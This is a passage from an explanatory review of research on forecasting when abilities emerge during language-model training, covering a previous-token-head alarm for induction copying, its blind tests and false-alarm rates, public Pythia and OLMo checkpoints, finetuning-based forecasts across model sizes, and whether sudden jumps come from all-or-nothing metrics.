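Forming the heads sooner doesn't always produce a better model. With a context of 1,024 tokens and the same total amount of text, the heads formed after fewer updates when batches were larger. But the final loss on held-out text was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose with larger batches.

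### Forecasting 30 runs with the same settings

The equation gives the same forecast for every run with the same batch and context size. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the single-author preprint behind the 466-run benchmark, tests whether the previous-token head can be used to distinguish such runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, varying only the seed.

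The event is the first time a network copies well, which Howe defines as a copy advantage of at least 2 nats at two checks in a row. The copy advantage is how much better the network predicts a random sequence when the sequence is repeated. A nat is a unit of log probability, and an advantage of 2 nats means the correct token is typically about 7.4 times as probable in the repeat. The alarm goes off when a first-layer head's attention to the preceding token reaches a score of 0.10.

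All 30 networks learned to copy, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median lead of 975. The networks learned to copy in almost the same order as their alarms came (a rank correlation of 0.977). An alarm based on the training loss, with a threshold chosen in hindsight, ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it detected the change as it was happening, too late to give useful warning.

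Howe used 15 of the runs to set an error range and the other 15 to check it. All 15 events fell within the forecast ranges, which were typically 300 steps wide. The event times spanned 1,750 steps, so the alarm predicts the timing of an individual run much better than the average of earlier runs would. The first-passage formula of Truong and colleagues did not show this improvement when they tested it on different seeds.

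Howe then trained new networks under changed conditions, without changing the forecasting rule. The table also includes a later blind test of a revised rule.

| Test | Events within the forecast range | False alarms in negative runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings, other seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network and less repetition, blind | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language, blind | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
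| New learning rate, revised rule, blind | 5 of 5 | 0 |

These tests cover one simple ability in very small networks, which acquire it without first memorising a training set.

### When the precursor forms for another reason

Of the 15 negative runs in the first row of the table, ten had no repeated passages and five had only one layer, which makes induction impossible. The alarm never went off in these runs, but the artificial language made false alarms easy to avoid. Apart from the repetition, a network needed only the current token to predict the next one, so a previous-token head was useful only for copying.

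Howe therefore designed a language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head helps whether or not anything repeats. In ten negative runs, the network could not learn to copy, but the head formed anyway and the alarm went off every time, between steps 650 and 4,400.

The fix is to raise an alarm only when the previous-token score and an early sign of copying in the network's predictions both pass their thresholds at the same check. Howe specified this combined alarm in advance. It raised no false alarms in the ten negative runs. In ten runs that did learn to copy, it put the events in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The early sign of copying was not reliable alone either, because it went off prematurely in two of the successful runs.

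Howe counts 33 negative runs in which the appropriate rule raised no false alarm. Even if all 33 were comparable, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. The choice of negative runs also matters, since the simple alarm looked perfect on the first set and then failed in the second language.

### From a fixed lead to a multiple

A fixed lead of 975 steps works only while training proceeds at about the same speed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The alarm still came at a similar fraction of the way to the event. Across 80 runs, the median fraction was 0.843 and the range was 0.739 to 0.898. Dividing 1 by these figures gives the revised rule:

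event step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step

For an alarm at step 5,400, the forecast is then that the event will happen at about step 6,430, with a range from about 5,990 to 7,340. The fixed rule would have given a range of 6,225 to 6,525 for the same alarm.

The revised range is 4.5 times as wide as the fixed one. Under the original settings, the revised range is hardly more informative than the earlier runs, which all learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. It becomes useful when a change to the training makes those times irrelevant.

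Howe found the constant fraction only after seeing the 80 runs, so the blind test at a new learning rate matters. All five events in that test fell within the range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step. A rule that is right only 55% of the time could still produce five successes, but the narrow spread of the multiples is encouraging. Howe has no tested explanation for the fraction and leaves open whether it changes with the architecture or the ability.

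### Evidence from public checkpoints

Howe also looked for the precursor in language models that other groups had trained. The five Pythia models in the test had between 70 and 410 million parameters. After 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was already about 0.37, while the copy advantage was only about 0.02 nats. At the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, the copy advantage was about 9.7 nats. In four of the five models, the previous-token head gave an earlier warning than a loss threshold chosen in hindsight.

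The same order appeared in two generations of OLMo, another family of open models. In the first, the previous-token head had formed by 8 billion tokens, and copying passed the 2-nat threshold by 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the head had formed by 1 billion tokens, when the model showed no copying. Copying was present by 21 billion. The checkpoints are too far apart to measure precisely how long before copying the head formed.

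All five Pythia models began to copy between the same two checkpoints. They share the same batch and context sizes, so this fits Aoyama and colleagues' finding that model size doesn't affect the timing. These models can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs, because they all began to copy in the same interval and Howe had no repeated runs that differed only in their seed.

However, the equation's predictions are too early for both families. For Pythia, which trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, it predicts the change at about 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe found almost no copying at 1.07 billion. For the first OLMo, which trains on about 4 million tokens per update, it predicts the change at a little over 1 billion, but copying was still below the threshold at 8 billion. Aoyama and colleagues had left OLMo out of their study because they expected its first checkpoint,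 at 4 billion tokens, to come after the change. Part of the disagreement may come from the definitions, since Aoyama and colleagues time the start of the rise in the induction score, whereas Howe waits for a large copy advantage.

An ability can also weaken after it appears. The induction score of the smallest Pythia model fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion training tokens, so a correct forecast of when an ability first appears doesn't guarantee that the finished model will have it.

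### Forecasting across model sizes

Warning signs that appear during a training run can't help a developer predict what a larger model will be able to do before training it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) address this problem for tasks on which current models score no better than chance. Fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models rise above chance, and more fine-tuning data lets even weaker ones do so. They measure how this point shifts with the amount of data, then extrapolate to predict when models given only a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, will rise above chance.

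They describe a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, where lower is better, and model accuracy on the task as

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the accuracy from guessing, E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise and A is how steeply it rises. With D fine-tuning examples, the turning point is

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the fine-tuned models. Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt gives the forecast.

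Snell and colleagues fitted this to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true turning point. They then left out the strongest of the small checkpoints to find how early a forecast could succeed.

| Benchmark | Compute at the turning point, relative to the strongest model used |
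|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

A tolerance of 0.1 nats in the loss can allow a large error in model size. In a separate forecast for the LLaMA 2 models, Snell and colleagues estimated that accuracy on a hard programming benchmark would start to rise once the loss fell about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

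The four benchmark tests were also retrospective, because larger models had already passed the turning points. The LLaMA 2 forecast is a real prediction, but checking it would require a larger model trained on similar data. Snell and colleagues note that developers have forecast performance across a 1,000-fold range of compute for tasks on which models already do better than chance. For tasks on which models still do no better than chance, their method has worked across only a two- to fourfold range, and they don't know whether it works for models with a different architecture or training method.

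A forecast based only on pretraining loss can also miss abilities that a model gains later through reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues' model went from solving no puzzles to solving nearly all of them without any further pretraining.

### Do some jumps come from the metric?

According to Snell and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argue that new abilities often seem to appear suddenly because researchers measure them with all-or-nothing scores. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right 50% of the time, independently of the others, the model answers 0.1% of questions correctly. At 80% per token it answers 11% correctly, and at 95% it answers 60%. Accuracy per token rises steadily, but the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Levi and colleagues made a similar point about the accuracy of their linear model.

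The argument doesn't explain every jump. Snell and colleagues still saw a jump on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer, a continuous measure. They add that users often care about the all-or-nothing score, because a program that is nearly right may still fail.

For induction heads, a continuous measure can even show the change more clearly. Aoyama and colleagues tracked attention to the correct next token, the head's contribution to that token's score, the token's average rank, and accuracy. All four changed abruptly at about the same time, with accuracy slightly behind. Accuracy would not change if the correct token's rank improved from last of 50,257 to second, but the average rank also improved abruptly. Muckatira and colleagues found that the difference in log probability between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences mostly rose over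 the same period as accuracy, which suggests that the improvement was real but not necessarily sudden.

A continuous measure that improves earlier than the usual score might serve as a warning. In Howe's 30 runs, however, the gradual improvement in copying before the jump had almost no relation to when the jump came (a rank correlation of −0.03). Measuring the previous-token head did give a useful warning, because copying depends on that head.

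### What a developer would need

To use such an alarm on a large model, a developer has to name the ability in advance and set a fixed threshold for it. Benchmarks already make this possible for many abilities. The developer also has to test the model often enough during training, which anyone with access to the training run can do. Outsiders have to rely on public checkpoints, which are often too far apart.

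A known precursor is much harder to find. The previous-token head is a precursor of copying, but Howe acknowledges that most abilities that cause concern have no known precursor. Finding one requires understanding how a model performs the task, and a broad ability such as deception may not depend on a single component. Routing measures like those of Li and colleagues don't require this understanding, but they haven't been scored as forecasts.

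Negative runs are missing too. Howe found no public set of models that includes them, and developers usually train a frontier model only once. A developer could in principle block an ability at any scale, as Howe did with copying, but a second frontier-scale run would be very expensive, and for many abilities nobody knows what to remove. Smaller negative runs would cost less, but a developer would have to show that the false-alarm rate measured on them also applies to the large model.

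Recalibrating after a change in training has the same problem, because it needs new finished runs. A developer could do these runs with small models if the multiple of 1.19 didn't depend on model size. The equation of Aoyama and colleagues gives some reason to hope that it doesn't, because model size didn't affect when induction heads formed in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But the multiple comes from small transformers learning artificial languages, and the public checkpoints are too far apart to check it in larger models.
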